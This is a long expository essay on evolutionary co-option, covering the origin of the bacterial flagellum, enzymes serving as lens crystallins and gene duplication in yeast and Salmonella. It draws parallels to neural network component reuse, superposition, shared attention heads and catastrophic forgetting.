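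Matzke thought Liu and Ochman's claim that the flagellum's core proteins are all related was obviously wrong. In *Update on PNAS flagellum paper* (The Panda's Thumb, 2007), he compared the shapes of flagellin and the export ATPase, only two links apart in their network of sequence matches. Related proteins usually keep similar shapes even after their sequences have drifted apart, but these two look nothing alike.

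Matzke then reran some of the searches for *Flagellum evolution kerfluffle continued* (2007), a post on The Panda's Thumb. Liu and Ochman had reported that flagellin from *E. coli* matched five other core proteins. The search program normally filters out stretches of sequence that tend to look alike for trivial reasons, but they had turned this filter off. With the filter on, two matches remained. The program also needs the number of sequences being searched, because a larger search turns up more good matches by chance. Once Matzke corrected for this, no significant matches were left.

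Matzke had rechecked only one protein from one species, but the evolutionary biologists Ford Doolittle and Olga Zhaxybayeva took his criticism seriously in the journal *Current Biology*. They also objected that Liu and Ochman had no rooted family trees to support their claim about the order in which the parts arose, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Current Biology on flagellum evolution* (2007).

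Pallen and Matzke had already concluded that the proteins of the rod, hook and filament arose by repeated duplication from just two ancestors, and this more modest claim still holds. Duplication therefore explains much of the tube, but not the export apparatus or the motor.

The list of 24 core genes is now out of date as well. In *The last bacterial common ancestor encoded a complex flagellum*, Selcuk, Andrianova and colleagues (2026) looked for related genes that had changed too much for earlier searches to detect, and traced 52 flagellar genes back to the last common ancestor of all bacteria. Most living bacteria use fewer than that, and they think many lineages have since lost genes. If they are right, the simplest living flagella are reduced versions of a complex one rather than survivors from an early stage. The early stages came before the last common ancestor, so comparing the flagella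 of living species can't recover them.

### The injectisome came second

Most of the evidence now favours the view that the injectisome evolved from the flagellum. For years the usual reply to Behe was the reverse, that the flagellum had evolved from the injectisome, a simpler machine. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The God Delusion* (2006) that the evolving flagellar motor had "commandeered" components of the injectisome.

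Abby and Rocha searched more than 1,000 genomes and found 699 flagella and 222 injectisomes. To learn which system is older, they needed a more distant relative of both to locate the starting point of the family tree. Only the export ATPase had similar enough relatives outside the two systems. In the resulting tree, the injectisomes formed one branch within the flagella, as they would if they had descended from a flagellum. Abby and Rocha repeated the analysis on 1,000 randomly resampled datasets, and 84% of the trees showed the flagellum as older. With a larger set of sequences, more than 72% did.

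These percentages measure how consistently the data support the result, not the probability that it is true, and all of them depend on a single gene. But other evidence supports the same result. Flagella occur in many more groups of bacteria than injectisomes do. The secretin, an essential part of the injectisome that forms its channel through the outer membrane, also seems to have been a late addition. Abby and Rocha found that injectisomes acquired secretins from other machines at least three times. The ancestral injectisome therefore probably had no secretin and could not yet deliver proteins into other cells.

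In one reconstruction, the type III secretion system evolved from the flagellum in stages. A flagellum first lost the genes it needed for swimming but could still move proteins across a membrane. It then gained new structural parts, later a secretin, and finally needles and tips suited to different hosts. Some soil bacteria related to *Myxococcus* may preserve something like an intermediate. Their version lacks some parts essential for swimming and others essential for injection. Its genes and their order have changed little in species that separated long ago, so it probably does something useful, though nobody knows what. Earlier researchers took it for a decaying relic.

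The injectisomes of rhizobia, which are nitrogen-fixing bacteria, show how an old part can limit a new one. Rhizobia replaced their first secretin with one from another machine, but kept the end of the old secretin that attaches to the inner ring. Abby and Rocha suggest that the new secretin could not attach by itself and needed this fragment as a link.

Later work mostly treats the order as settled. For example, the review *Virulence-associated type III secretion systems in Gram-negative bacteria* states without qualification that the injectisome evolved from the flagellar system. *More obsolete Dawkinsian evidence for evolution* (2021), a blog post, uses a detailed structure of the flagellar motor to argue that injectisome parts could not simply have been commandeered, because even corresponding parts differ greatly. That argument is weaker, because two machines that have evolved separately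 for so long would differ greatly whichever came first.

### What is left of the reply to Behe

The reply can no longer rely on the injectisome as the flagellum's ancestor. Ten proteins in the table have known relatives outside the flagellum only in the injectisome, so they are no longer evidence of a use before the flagellum. Biologists have not confidently identified any molecular machine in living organisms as an early stage of the flagellum. In *Bacterial flagellar diversity and evolution*, Snyder, Loman and colleagues warn against simple accounts of how it began.

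But the third premise is still false as a general claim, because a subset of the parts can be useful without the rest. The injectisome is younger than the flagellum, but it still shows that a machine based on the export apparatus can work without a hook, filament or motor. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects and cannot swim, has kept only the base of its flagellum, and biologists have proposed that it uses this to secrete proteins. In *Campylobacter jejuni*, some flagella export proteins that help the bacterium cause disease.

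The last common ancestor of bacteria had a flagellum long before animals or plants existed, so the export apparatus cannot have originally served to inject proteins into their cells. It might have secreted proteins into the surroundings, but that is a guess based on what such systems can do today. Co-option removes Behe's reason for thinking that the flagellum could not have evolved, but it does not show how the flagellum evolved.

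### Regaining a flagellum in four days

Biologists can disable a flagellum and observe how the bacteria evolve, though they cannot rerun the flagellum's origin. In *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*, Taylor, Mulley and colleagues (2015) took the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and deleted the gene for FleQ, the master regulator that switches on the flagellum-building genes. The bacteria also lacked a slippery substance that would have let them slide. The team put the bacteria on soft agar, where they used up the food around them and began to starve. Any mutant that could move would reach fresh food.

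Within 96 hours, mutants were spreading across the plates with new flagella. They had not repaired FleQ. Instead they had recruited NtrC, a regulator that normally switches on genes for taking up and using nitrogen. NtrC is a distant relative of FleQ, and about 30% of its amino acids are the same. It took two mutations:

1. The first mutation made NtrC overactive. A second protein, NtrB, normally activates NtrC by attaching a phosphate to it when nitrogen is scarce. In most lines the mutation was in NtrB and left it permanently switched on, while in others it was in one of two further nitrogen genes. There was now so much active NtrC that some of it began to switch on flagellar genes too. The bacteria spread slowly, though the team could not see any flagella under an electron microscope.

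2. The second mutation was in NtrC itself, usually in or near the section that binds to DNA. It made NtrC better at switching on flagellar genes and worse at switching on nitrogen genes. The activity of the flagellar genes rose to normal levels, and the bacteria spread quickly.

The first step was useful by itself, because slow spreading is better than starving. But when ammonium was the only source of nitrogen, both kinds of mutant grew more slowly than their parent strain, probably because they took up so much ammonium that it poisoned them. In a thesis at the University of Reading, Altamirano found that this drawback delays the recovery of swimming, which took an average of 5.5 days on ammonium, compared with 2.9 on glutamine, another source of nitrogen.

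The new arrangement is also crude, because NtrC now has to be active all the time to keep the flagellum working. As a result, the cell probably can no longer adjust its flagella or its use of nitrogen to its surroundings. In *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks* (2015), Taylor, Mulley and colleagues suggest that selection might later restore this control, perhaps after a duplication of NtrC that allows each copy to specialize.

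NtrC belongs to a family of 22 related regulators, several of which resemble FleQ more closely than it does. Taylor and colleagues think NtrC took over because starvation had already made it active. A follow-up study, *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, tested whether other regulators could replace FleQ when NtrC was also deleted. The bacteria could still regain their flagella by recruiting another member of the family. So more than one member can replace FleQ, but some are more likely to do so than others. The review *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* reports the same pattern in other systems.

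The experiment is strong evidence about co-option because the researchers already knew NtrC's original function and could compare each mutant with its ancestor. It is much weaker evidence about the origin of flagella, because the bacteria still had all the genes for the motor, rod, hook and filament, and lacked only the regulator that switched them on. Taylor and colleagues expect entirely new functions to take longer to evolve and to need more mutations.

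### The same argument about neural networks

Pretraining may already have built the components a language model needs for a certain ability or goal, and researchers have found reused components of this kind in some fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect the existing components, much as two mutations connected NtrC to the genes for a complete flagellum. So an argument like Behe's, that fine-tuning could never produce the ability or goal because it would require several new components at once, could fail.

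The argument is probably weaker for networks than for bacteria. Gradient descent responds to very small improvements in the loss, so it may still improve a component that works badly. But the first changes have to help, just as slow spreading helped the bacteria.

None of this shows that the components exist. If Taylor and colleagues had deleted the genes for the rod, hook and filament as well as FleQ, two small mutations would not have brought the flagellum back. Both sides of the dispute about the flagellum assumed too much. Minnich took it for granted that thirty proteins had no relatives, and Dawkins took it for granted that the injectisome was older. Similarly, "the model could have built this from parts it already had" is only a hypothesis until someone finds the parts in the base model.

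The follow-up experiment on NtrC suggests how to test whether a fine-tuned model reuses a particular component. Researchers could disable the suspected component in the base model, repeat the fine-tuning, and measure whether the model still learns the new behaviour and how long it takes. If it learns much more slowly, the component probably contributed to the behaviour. If it learns just as quickly, it may have recruited a different component, as the bacteria did, and researchers would have to examine the model again to identify it.

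## Lens proteins that double as enzymes, and network units with several roles

When mutations adapted NtrC to switch on flagellar genes, it became worse at its original role. Some lens proteins, by contrast, have probably kept two roles since before birds and crocodiles separated. Biologists can study both roles in living animals, so these proteins are among the best-understood cases of co-option. They can be compared to neural network units that respond to several unrelated things, but part of that comparison is misleading.

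### What a lens needs from its proteins

A lens has to bend light without scattering it. Its cells are full of dissolved protein, with the highest concentration at the centre, and this gradient gives the lens its focusing power. The lens stays clear only if the protein is spread evenly at very small scales, because clumps scatter light and can cause a cataract. A lens has no blood supply, and the cells at its centre have lost their nuclei, so they cannot replace damaged protein. Wistow (2012) points out in *The human crystallin gene families* that the proteins therefore have to last the animal's whole life.

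Crystallins, the abundant proteins of the lens, make up 80–90% of its soluble protein. A protein needs no particular chemical ability to meet the requirements above. It might serve as a crystallin if it dissolves well, stays folded for years and does not stick to its neighbours.

Biologists long assumed that crystallins had no role outside the lens. The α-crystallins and β/γ-crystallins, which nearly all vertebrates have, seemed to fit this view. But researchers kept finding crystallins that only some animals have, such as δ-crystallin in birds and reptiles and ε-crystallin in many birds and crocodiles.

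The first sign of a different history came in 1982, when Ingolia and Craig found that α-crystallins are related to fruit fly stress proteins, which help stop other proteins from clumping when a cell overheats. Then Wistow, Mulders and de Jong reported in *The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase as a structural protein* (1987) that duck ε-crystallin appeared to be identical to lactate dehydrogenase B, an enzyme that helps cells get energy from sugar. The lens protein also worked as an enzyme. In the same year, Wistow and Piatigorsky matched three more crystallins to enzymes.

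These matches left open whether each crystallin and its enzyme came from one gene or from two similar ones. In 1988, DNA tests showed that the duck has a single gene for both ε-crystallin and lactate dehydrogenase B. Piatigorsky (1998), in *Gene Sharing in Lens and Cornea*, lists further cases in which one gene serves both roles:

| Crystallin | Role outside the lens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| αB | Stress protein | Mammals |
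| ε | Lactate dehydrogenase B | Duck |
| δ2 | Argininosuccinate lyase | Duck |
| τ | α-enolase | Duck |
| ζ | Quinone reductase | Guinea pig |
| η | Retinaldehyde dehydrogenase | Elephant shrew |

The main crystallins of the human lens, α, β and γ, are not enzymes. But Wistow notes that the developing lens also makes large amounts of an enzyme, betaine-homocysteine methyltransferase. Its gene is the most active in a sample from the fetal lens.

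### A new role through a change in expression

Piatigorsky and colleagues called this arrangement gene sharing, meaning that one gene makes a protein with two entirely different functions. Biologists also say that such a protein "moonlights", a word Natural History (2002) applies to crystallins. Unlike "moonlighting", the term "gene sharing" also indicates that a single gene is responsible for both functions.

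Little had to change for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase to become ε-crystallin. Each gene has DNA switches that control where and how strongly it is expressed, or used to make protein. If a change in those switches makes lens cells produce an enzyme in huge quantities, the enzyme becomes a crystallin without any change to the protein itself. In many seabirds and waterfowl, lactate dehydrogenase makes up 10–25% of the soluble protein in the lens, far more than the cells could need for getting energy.

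τ-crystallin is a similar case. According to *Tau-crystallin/alpha-enolase* (1988), the RNA message for this protein is 25 times as abundant in the lens of a duck embryo as in its liver. The lens protein has lost most of its activity as an enzyme, probably through ageing, so the lens apparently uses it for some structural property.

In guinea pigs, the gene for ζ-crystallin gained a second pattern of expression without losing the first. It has two promoters, which are stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. One works in the liver and the other in the lens.

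It is less clear why these particular enzymes became crystallins. The variety of crystallins suggests that many stable proteins would have worked, and that chance played a large part in which ones were recruited. But some may have brought an extra benefit. *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins* (Wistow, 1995) discusses the idea that ε-crystallin reduces ultraviolet glare by binding NADH, a small molecule that absorbs ultraviolet light. The birds that have ε-crystallin mostly hunt over water or feed in bright light, whereas owls, sparrows and chickens lack it. This pattern fits the idea, but there is no direct evidence that the lens works this way.

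In Gould and Vrba's terms, lactate dehydrogenase is an adaptation for metabolism and an exaptation for vision. The order in which the two roles evolved is much more certain than it was for feathers, because enzymes like this one are far older than eyes.

### How one role constrains the other

Once a protein has two roles, any change to its gene affects both. Lactate dehydrogenase is an example. In vertebrates generally, the enzyme has the amino acids asparagine and phenylalanine at positions 114 and 118, but in most species that also use it as a crystallin, both are glycine. The phenylalanine forms a water-repelling bump on the protein's surface, while the glycines leave a flat patch. Wistow infers that the bump might make proteins stick together at the concentrations found in a lens. The change probably doesn't help the enzyme work, since no other vertebrate has it, but the duck's heart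 still has to use the altered version.

The chimney swift and Anna's hummingbird seem to have avoided this compromise. Their lenses contain plenty of ε-crystallin, but it has the original two amino acids. Both birds use energy very quickly, so even a slightly less efficient enzyme might harm them. The swift also has no detectable δ-crystallin, and the hummingbird has much less than is usual for a bird. Wistow suggests that the original form of lactate dehydrogenase may stick to δ-crystallin, and that these birds avoided this problem because they evolved to have less δ-crystallin instead of an altered enzyme.

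This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is only a comparison between species. Swifts and hummingbirds also belong to the same order, so they may represent a single evolutionary event. Measuring how much the glycines impair the enzyme in a working heart would be a better test.

Biologists often infer that a protein has an essential function if it has changed little over a long time, but this can mislead them when the protein has more than one role. Crystallins have changed little, yet very different proteins can do the same work in a lens. Piatigorsky thinks some crystallins have probably stayed the same because of their roles outside the lens. Blind mole rats provide some support for this, since their crystallins have changed less than one would expect if they mattered only for vision.

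### The two genes for δ-crystallin

δ-crystallin shows what can happen after a gene has taken on two roles. It is closely related to argininosuccinate lyase, an enzyme that mammals use in making urea. Chickens have two neighbouring genes for it, and the two proteins have 91% of their amino acids in common. The δ2 gene makes the working enzyme. The δ1 gene makes nearly all the δ-crystallin in the lens, and its protein has no detectable enzyme activity.

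Ducks use both δ-crystallin genes heavily in the lens. Crude extract of duck lens had a quarter of the enzyme activity of the purified human enzyme, and this activity does no obvious harm to the duck's sight. So δ2 is a case of gene sharing in the duck, while in the chicken the roles have largely separated.

Piatigorsky argues that the enzyme became a crystallin before its gene was copied. Each chicken gene contains a DNA switch, and the two switches produce equally strong expression in lens cells. The δ2 gene is also more active in the embryo's lens than in any other tissue examined, even though it contributes little protein there. Both findings would make sense if the genes had inherited their lens expression from a single ancestor. That ancestor may have resembled the mammalian gene, since *Structure of the rat argininosuccinate lyase gene* reports that rats have only one copy, built on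 the same plan as the chicken genes.

Wistow explains the later split by adaptive conflict, in which a change that improves one role damages the other. Gene duplication can end this conflict because a copy that specializes for the lens no longer has to work as an enzyme. Similarly, one octopus crystallin evolved from a different enzyme and has almost lost its enzymatic activity. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Structure of a Highly Active Cephalopod S-crystallin Mutant*, restored the activity with four mutations.

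But a second copy may also help the first instead of taking over one of its jobs. Mammals have two α-crystallins, αA and αB, which arose by gene duplication. When researchers disabled the αA gene in mice, the mice developed cataracts containing clumps of αB. The specialized copy, αA, may therefore have spread because it kept the older protein, αB, dissolved.

### Three features in two dimensions

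Researchers call network units polysemantic when they respond to several unrelated features. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the units' resemblance to proteins with two roles may be superficial. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory, much of which starts from a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022.

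The toy model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each direction. The vector b is an offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible.

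Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. Three directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane, so at least two of them must overlap. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and the product of any two is −0.5. With b set to zero, the results are as follows:

| Active features | x | WᵀWx | x′ |
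|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Two | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly, because the interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, so h is the same as if none were active.

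A more elaborate decoder could fix only one of the last two failures. If it assumed that at most two features were active, it could recover the pair correctly, but no decoder could recover all three, because h contains no trace of them.

This arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. Suppose each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, with a value of 1. The average squared error is then about 0.00015. A model that gave two features a dimension each and ignored the third would have an error of 0.01, more than 60 times as much. But if each feature were active on half the inputs, superposition would be worse.

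The first of the two units, which holds the first number in h, responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. But polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because two features can be at right angles to each other while both are at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Each unit then responds to both features, but the features do not interfere with each other.

Estimates of a language model's features are harder to check than those of a toy model, where researchers chose the features themselves. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

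### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Superposition is poor evidence of co-option. The three features in the example share two units, but none of them uses anything that another does, and they could concern topics as unrelated as French, dogs and tax law. A component that carries out the same operation for several tasks is closer to gene sharing.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made an early measurement of this kind of sharing in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI, on two tasks. In the first, the text mentions two people, such as Matthew and Robert, and Robert then gives a ring to someone. The model has to supply "Matthew". In the second, the text lists three objects with their colours, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

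To find the heads that mattered, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one component's effect on particular later components. The circuit for names works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Mover heads copy the name that they still attend to, which is usually the right one.

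The circuit for colours also begins by detecting a repeated word, here the object in the question. A different set of heads then directs the mover heads towards the right colour, instead of away from the wrong ones. Both tasks use mostly the same mover heads. When Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were shared.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour task right. It always chose one of the three listed colours, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads were active but spread their effect over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads, and one other from the circuit for names, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so this does not show what the model could do unaided. More informatively, the mover heads then attended less to the wrong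 colours, as they do with names. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore worked in the colour task, even though the model normally made no good use of it there.

The 78% figure may not generalize to other tasks. Both tasks require the model to copy a word from earlier in the text, so they are a favourable case for finding overlap. The figure also depends on the threshold for counting a head as important, and Merullo and colleagues say that they have no exact way to measure overlap. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names had essentially no overlap with a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater.

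In a 2024 study described in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues varied the wording of the names task and found that the model reused the circuit with some additional connections. The 2026 paper also found that heads selected using symbolic prompts had effects on prompts in ordinary language. This suggests partial reuse, but both kinds of prompt asked for a yes or no, so the shared heads might only have helped to produce the answer. The paper concludes that researchers should presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

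These results do not show which task the mover heads served first. GPT-2 learned to handle names and colours during the same pretraining, and the heads may have served both tasks from the start. To call this co-option, researchers would need training checkpoints in which the heads already worked for one task but not yet for the other.

### Where the comparison with proteins fails

Even shared attention heads differ from gene sharing in Piatigorsky's strict sense, which requires a protein to use different properties in its two roles. Lactate dehydrogenase speeds up a reaction in the heart but bends light in the lens because it is abundant there. A mover head copies a word in both tasks, so it is more like αB-crystallin, which prevents other proteins from clumping in both muscle and the lens.

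A more basic difference between superposition and gene sharing is that superposed features interfere only when they are active together. Two features that were never active together could share the same space without interference. The duck's enzyme carries out its two roles largely in different tissues, and each cell makes its own supply, so what happens in the heart does not disturb the lens. The constraint is that one gene's sequence has to suit both tissues, which would remain true even if the two roles never occurred at the same moment.

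A shared attention head is more like the gene in this respect, since training that changes it for one task can also change how it works in another. Piatigorsky similarly warns that gene therapy that alters a gene for one function may damage another function that nobody knew about. Engineers who disable a head to remove one fault from a model face the same risk, for instance if that head contributes to several biases in the model's answers.

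## Gene duplication in yeast, and forgetting in trained networks

Copying a gene can end a conflict between its two roles, as may have happened with δ-crystallin. Cells copy genes by accident fairly often. Ordinary training never copies a network's components in this way, and a network that learns a new task often loses an old skill.

### How both copies can survive

Birchler (2024) notes in *When is it subfunctionalization and when is it not?* that a lineage usually returns to a single copy after a gene duplication. While both copies work, either can break without much harm, so selection does little to protect them. Biologists have proposed several explanations for the pairs that survive.

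In Susumu Ohno's classic account, one copy of a duplicated gene keeps the old role while the other accumulates mutations, until a mutation happens to give it a new role. *Molecular evolution accompanying functional divergence of duplicated genes* describes the main difficulty, known as Ohno's dilemma. Useful mutations are rare, so the idle copy may well disappear before one occurs.

Allan Force and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a pair of duplicate genes can survive without either copy gaining a new role. Suppose a gene works in the liver and the eye, with a separate DNA switch for each. After the gene is duplicated, one copy loses its liver switch and the other loses its eye switch. Neither loss harms the animal, but afterwards it needs both copies.

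Another model, escape from adaptive conflict, starts with a gene whose two roles already conflict. After duplication, selection can improve each copy for a different role.

In the innovation-amplification-divergence model, the second role also exists before the gene is duplicated, but only as a weak side activity. *Mutations that improve efficiency of a weak-link enzyme are rare* explains that a change in the environment makes the side activity useful, and that extra copies of the gene then help immediately because the cell makes more of the inefficient enzyme. If a mutation makes one copy much better at the new activity, the cell no longer needs so many copies and can lose the extra ones.

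| Model | When the second role begins | What selection does after duplication |
|---|---|---|
| New function (Ohno) | After duplication | Preserves the old role in one copy, and favours the new role in the other once it appears |
| Division of old functions (Force) | Before duplication | Preserves what each copy still does, but need not favour any change |
| Escape from adaptive conflict | Before duplication | Favours improvements in both copies |
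| Innovation-amplification-divergence | Before duplication, as a weak activity | Favours extra copies immediately, then improvements in some of them |

It is often hard to tell which model fits a real pair. *Imbalanced positive selection maintains the functional divergence of duplicated DIHYDROKAEMPFEROL 4-REDUCTASE genes* found signs of positive selection on both copies of a gene in skullcap plants, as escape from adaptive conflict predicts. But the researchers could not rule out the models of Ohno and Force, because they had no evidence that the enzymes' activity had changed. Birchler also warns that a difference in where or how strongly two copies are active does not by itself show that they have divided the old functions.

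Rebuilding the ancestor gives better evidence. *Reconstruction of Ancestral Metabolic Enzymes Reveals Molecular Mechanisms Underlying Evolutionary Innovation* reports this for a family of yeast enzymes that digest sugars. Several ancestral enzymes had more than one activity, and the two main activities were hard to improve together in one protein. Most of the results fitted escape from adaptive conflict, though the researchers were reluctant to assign the family decisively to one model.

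### GAL1 and GAL3

Two genes that brewer's yeast uses to live on the sugar galactose are a well-studied case of escape from adaptive conflict. GAL1 makes an enzyme that helps break galactose down. GAL3 makes a protein that detects galactose and helps switch on the genes for using it, including GAL1. The switch works like this:

1. A protein called Gal4 sits on the DNA beside these genes, ready to switch them on.
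2. When there is no galactose, another protein, Gal80, covers the part of Gal4 that would do so.
3. When galactose enters the cell, it activates Gal3, which binds Gal80 and keeps it away from Gal4.
4. Gal4 switches the genes on.

The two genes descend from a single gene, which duplicated about 100 million years ago when the whole genome of the yeast's ancestor did. *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a yeast whose lineage branched off before the duplication, still has one gene that does both jobs.

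*Polyploidy and the Evolution of Complex Traits* explains that the two jobs call for different patterns of expression. It would be efficient to make almost none of the enzyme until galactose arrives and then a lot, but the cell needs some of the detector beforehand to respond to galactose at all. If one gene does both jobs, its expression has to be a compromise. *Modeling the evolution of a classic genetic switch* (Josephides and Moses, 2011) reports that in brewer's yeast, the activity of GAL1 rises 100- to 1,000-fold in galactose, but that of GAL3 rises only 3- to 5-fold.

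Chris Todd Hittinger and Sean Carroll tested this explanation in 2007. They swapped regions of the two genes in brewer's yeast and inserted the single gene from another species, as Devitt (2007) describes in *A gene divided reveals details of natural selection*. In the crucial test, on modified *K. lactis*, raising the expression of the enzyme function improved fitness, whereas raising that of the detector function reduced it, according to *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes*. This is direct evidence of a conflict between the two functions, although *K. lactis* is only a stand-in for the ancestor and has had as long to change as brewer's yeast.

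Using a computer model, Josephides and Moses estimated that galactose raised the amount of the enzyme only 6-fold in their reconstructed ancestor, compared with 105-fold in brewer's yeast. Much of the difference comes from the DNA beside the genes. GAL1 has three main binding sites for Gal4, spaced so that neighbouring Gal4 proteins strengthen each other's effect. The single gene also has three, but their spacing prevents this, and GAL3 has kept just one. The model also suggested that the order of the changes mattered. Among 120 possible routes from the ancestor to brewer's yeast, none was best at every step for all three properties they measured.

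The copies took a long time to specialize. In *Ongoing resolution of duplicate gene functions* (2016), Kuang, Hutchins and colleagues studied *Saccharomyces uvarum*, a close relative of brewer's yeast. Deleting GAL3 delays the growth of brewer's yeast on galactose by several days, but it delayed *S. uvarum* by only a few hours, probably because its GAL1 can still do much of GAL3's job. When they gave *S. uvarum* the GAL1 promoter from brewer's yeast, most of the long delay appeared. The GAL3 protein of *S. uvarum* can still work as the enzyme, too. Kuang and colleagues conclude that much of the specialization in brewer's yeast happened after the two species separated, long after the duplication.

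### Watching copies diverge in *Salmonella*

Although nobody saw the GAL genes diverge, Joakim Näsvall and colleagues watched bacterial genes do so in an experiment described in *Real-Time Evolution of New Genes by Innovation, Amplification, and Divergence* (2012). They used *Salmonella* that lacked TrpF, an enzyme for making the amino acid tryptophan, and had an altered version of HisA, a related enzyme that normally helps make the amino acid histidine. The altered enzyme could do both jobs, but only weakly. The team grew the bacteria without either amino acid, so the cells needed both enzyme activities to grow.

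The bacteria first multiplied the gene, in some cases to 20 copies, according to Uppsala University's *Evolution of new genes in the laboratory in real time* (2012). Mutations then made some copies better at producing histidine, some at producing tryptophan, and a few at both. Selection no longer protected the less improved copies, so the bacteria could lose them. This took fewer than 3,000 generations, or about a year.

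The experiment shows that amplification and divergence can work, but the researchers supplied the new TrpF activity themselves. Ordinary HisA has no detectable TrpF activity, as Lundin, Näsvall and Andersson (2020) report in *Mutational Pathways and Trade-Offs Between HisA and TrpF Functions*. In the experiment, the researchers also placed the gene where bacteria easily make extra copies, and kept it permanently switched on.

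Lundin and colleagues then looked at what happens when selection favours only the new activity. They found 16 single mutations that gave HisA some TrpF activity, but only three of these mutants could still perform its original function. They put 12 of the mutants, including those three, through three more rounds of mutation and selection for better TrpF activity. By the end, none had any HisA activity. Random mutations rarely destroy HisA's activity, so improving the new function probably caused the loss.

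A later experiment suggests that copying a gene is often unnecessary. Näsvall and Abdalaal (2026), in *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF*, again removed TrpF but left the gene for HisA, and the other genes relevant to making tryptophan, in their normal form and place. They gave 56 populations a little tryptophan at the start of each cycle, and selection for making it began when this ran out. In 24 of the populations, they had also raised the mutation rate by disabling the gene *mutS*. Of the 56 populations, 34 evolved the ability to grow without added tryptophan: 11 through mutations in the gene for HisA, 21 through mutations in a different gene, *trpA*, and two by an unidentified route. Only one population had multiplied either gene, and its roughly eight copies were identical.

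How much of the old function the bacteria kept depended on which gene had mutated. All the HisA mutants grew more slowly than normal bacteria even when tryptophan was available, but six of the ten *trpA* variants showed no measurable loss of their original function. Duplication is therefore most useful when the conflict between a gene's two roles is severe. However, the populations evolved for only 85 or 430 generations, so some might have duplicated and specialized their genes later.

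### One weight and two tasks

Lundin and colleagues' mutants lost their old activity because selection favoured only the new one. Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks happens for a similar reason, and a network with a single weight w is enough to show it. Suppose the losses on two tasks are

L₁ = (w − 1)²

L₂ = (w + 1)²

The first task needs w = 1 and the second needs w = −1. The total loss is 2w² + 2, which is never less than 2.

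| Training | w | Loss on first task | Loss on second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First task, then second only | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A separate copy for each task | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on both tasks at once gives the best compromise for a single weight, so engineers often mix old examples into new training data. Having two copies of the weight removes the conflict, as long as something selects the right copy for each task.

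Real networks have many weights, so they may be able to learn a new task without giving up the old one. But gradient descent can cause forgetting even when it is avoidable. Suppose we add a second weight, v, which the first task doesn't use, and the second loss becomes (w + v + 1)². After training on the first task, w = 1 and v = 0. Setting v to −2 and leaving w alone would solve both tasks perfectly. But the gradient of the new loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent moves each of them by −1. It stops at w = 0 and v = −1, where the loss on the first task has risen from 0 to 1.

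Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an influential early remedy. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance to the old task from the average squared gradient of the log-probability the network gives to its outputs. In the two-weight example, v has no effect on the old task, so its importance is zero and the penalty holds only w in place. Training then moves v to −2, and both losses reach zero.

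The penalty works here because the network has a spare weight. With only one weight, the penalty can only shift the compromise between the two losses. For instance, adding 3(w − 1)² to the second loss moves the weight to w = 0.5, where the first loss is 0.25 and the second is 2.25. The method also estimates importance at a single setting of the weights and treats each weight separately, so it can misjudge the effect of large changes or of changing several weights that work together.

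### Copies that developers make

The main difference from gene duplication is that ordinary gradient descent changes a component without first copying it. The old function survives only if the change does not affect it, or if other parts of the network take over the work. Training makes no copies partly because copies are less useful in a network. *Salmonella* got more activity from a weak enzyme by making more copies of its gene, whereas training can strengthen a component by increasing the weights on its output, which does not create a spare that could specialize.

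Developers can make the copy themselves, most simply by saving the whole model before fine-tuning it. Low-rank adapters also preserve the original weights, by freezing them and training a much smaller set of added weights. In the one-weight example, w would stay at 1 and the adapter would add −2 for the second task. Removing the adapter restores the first skill exactly. But while the adapter is active, the loss on the first task is still 4, so it protects the first skill only if someone can switch it off when that skill is needed.

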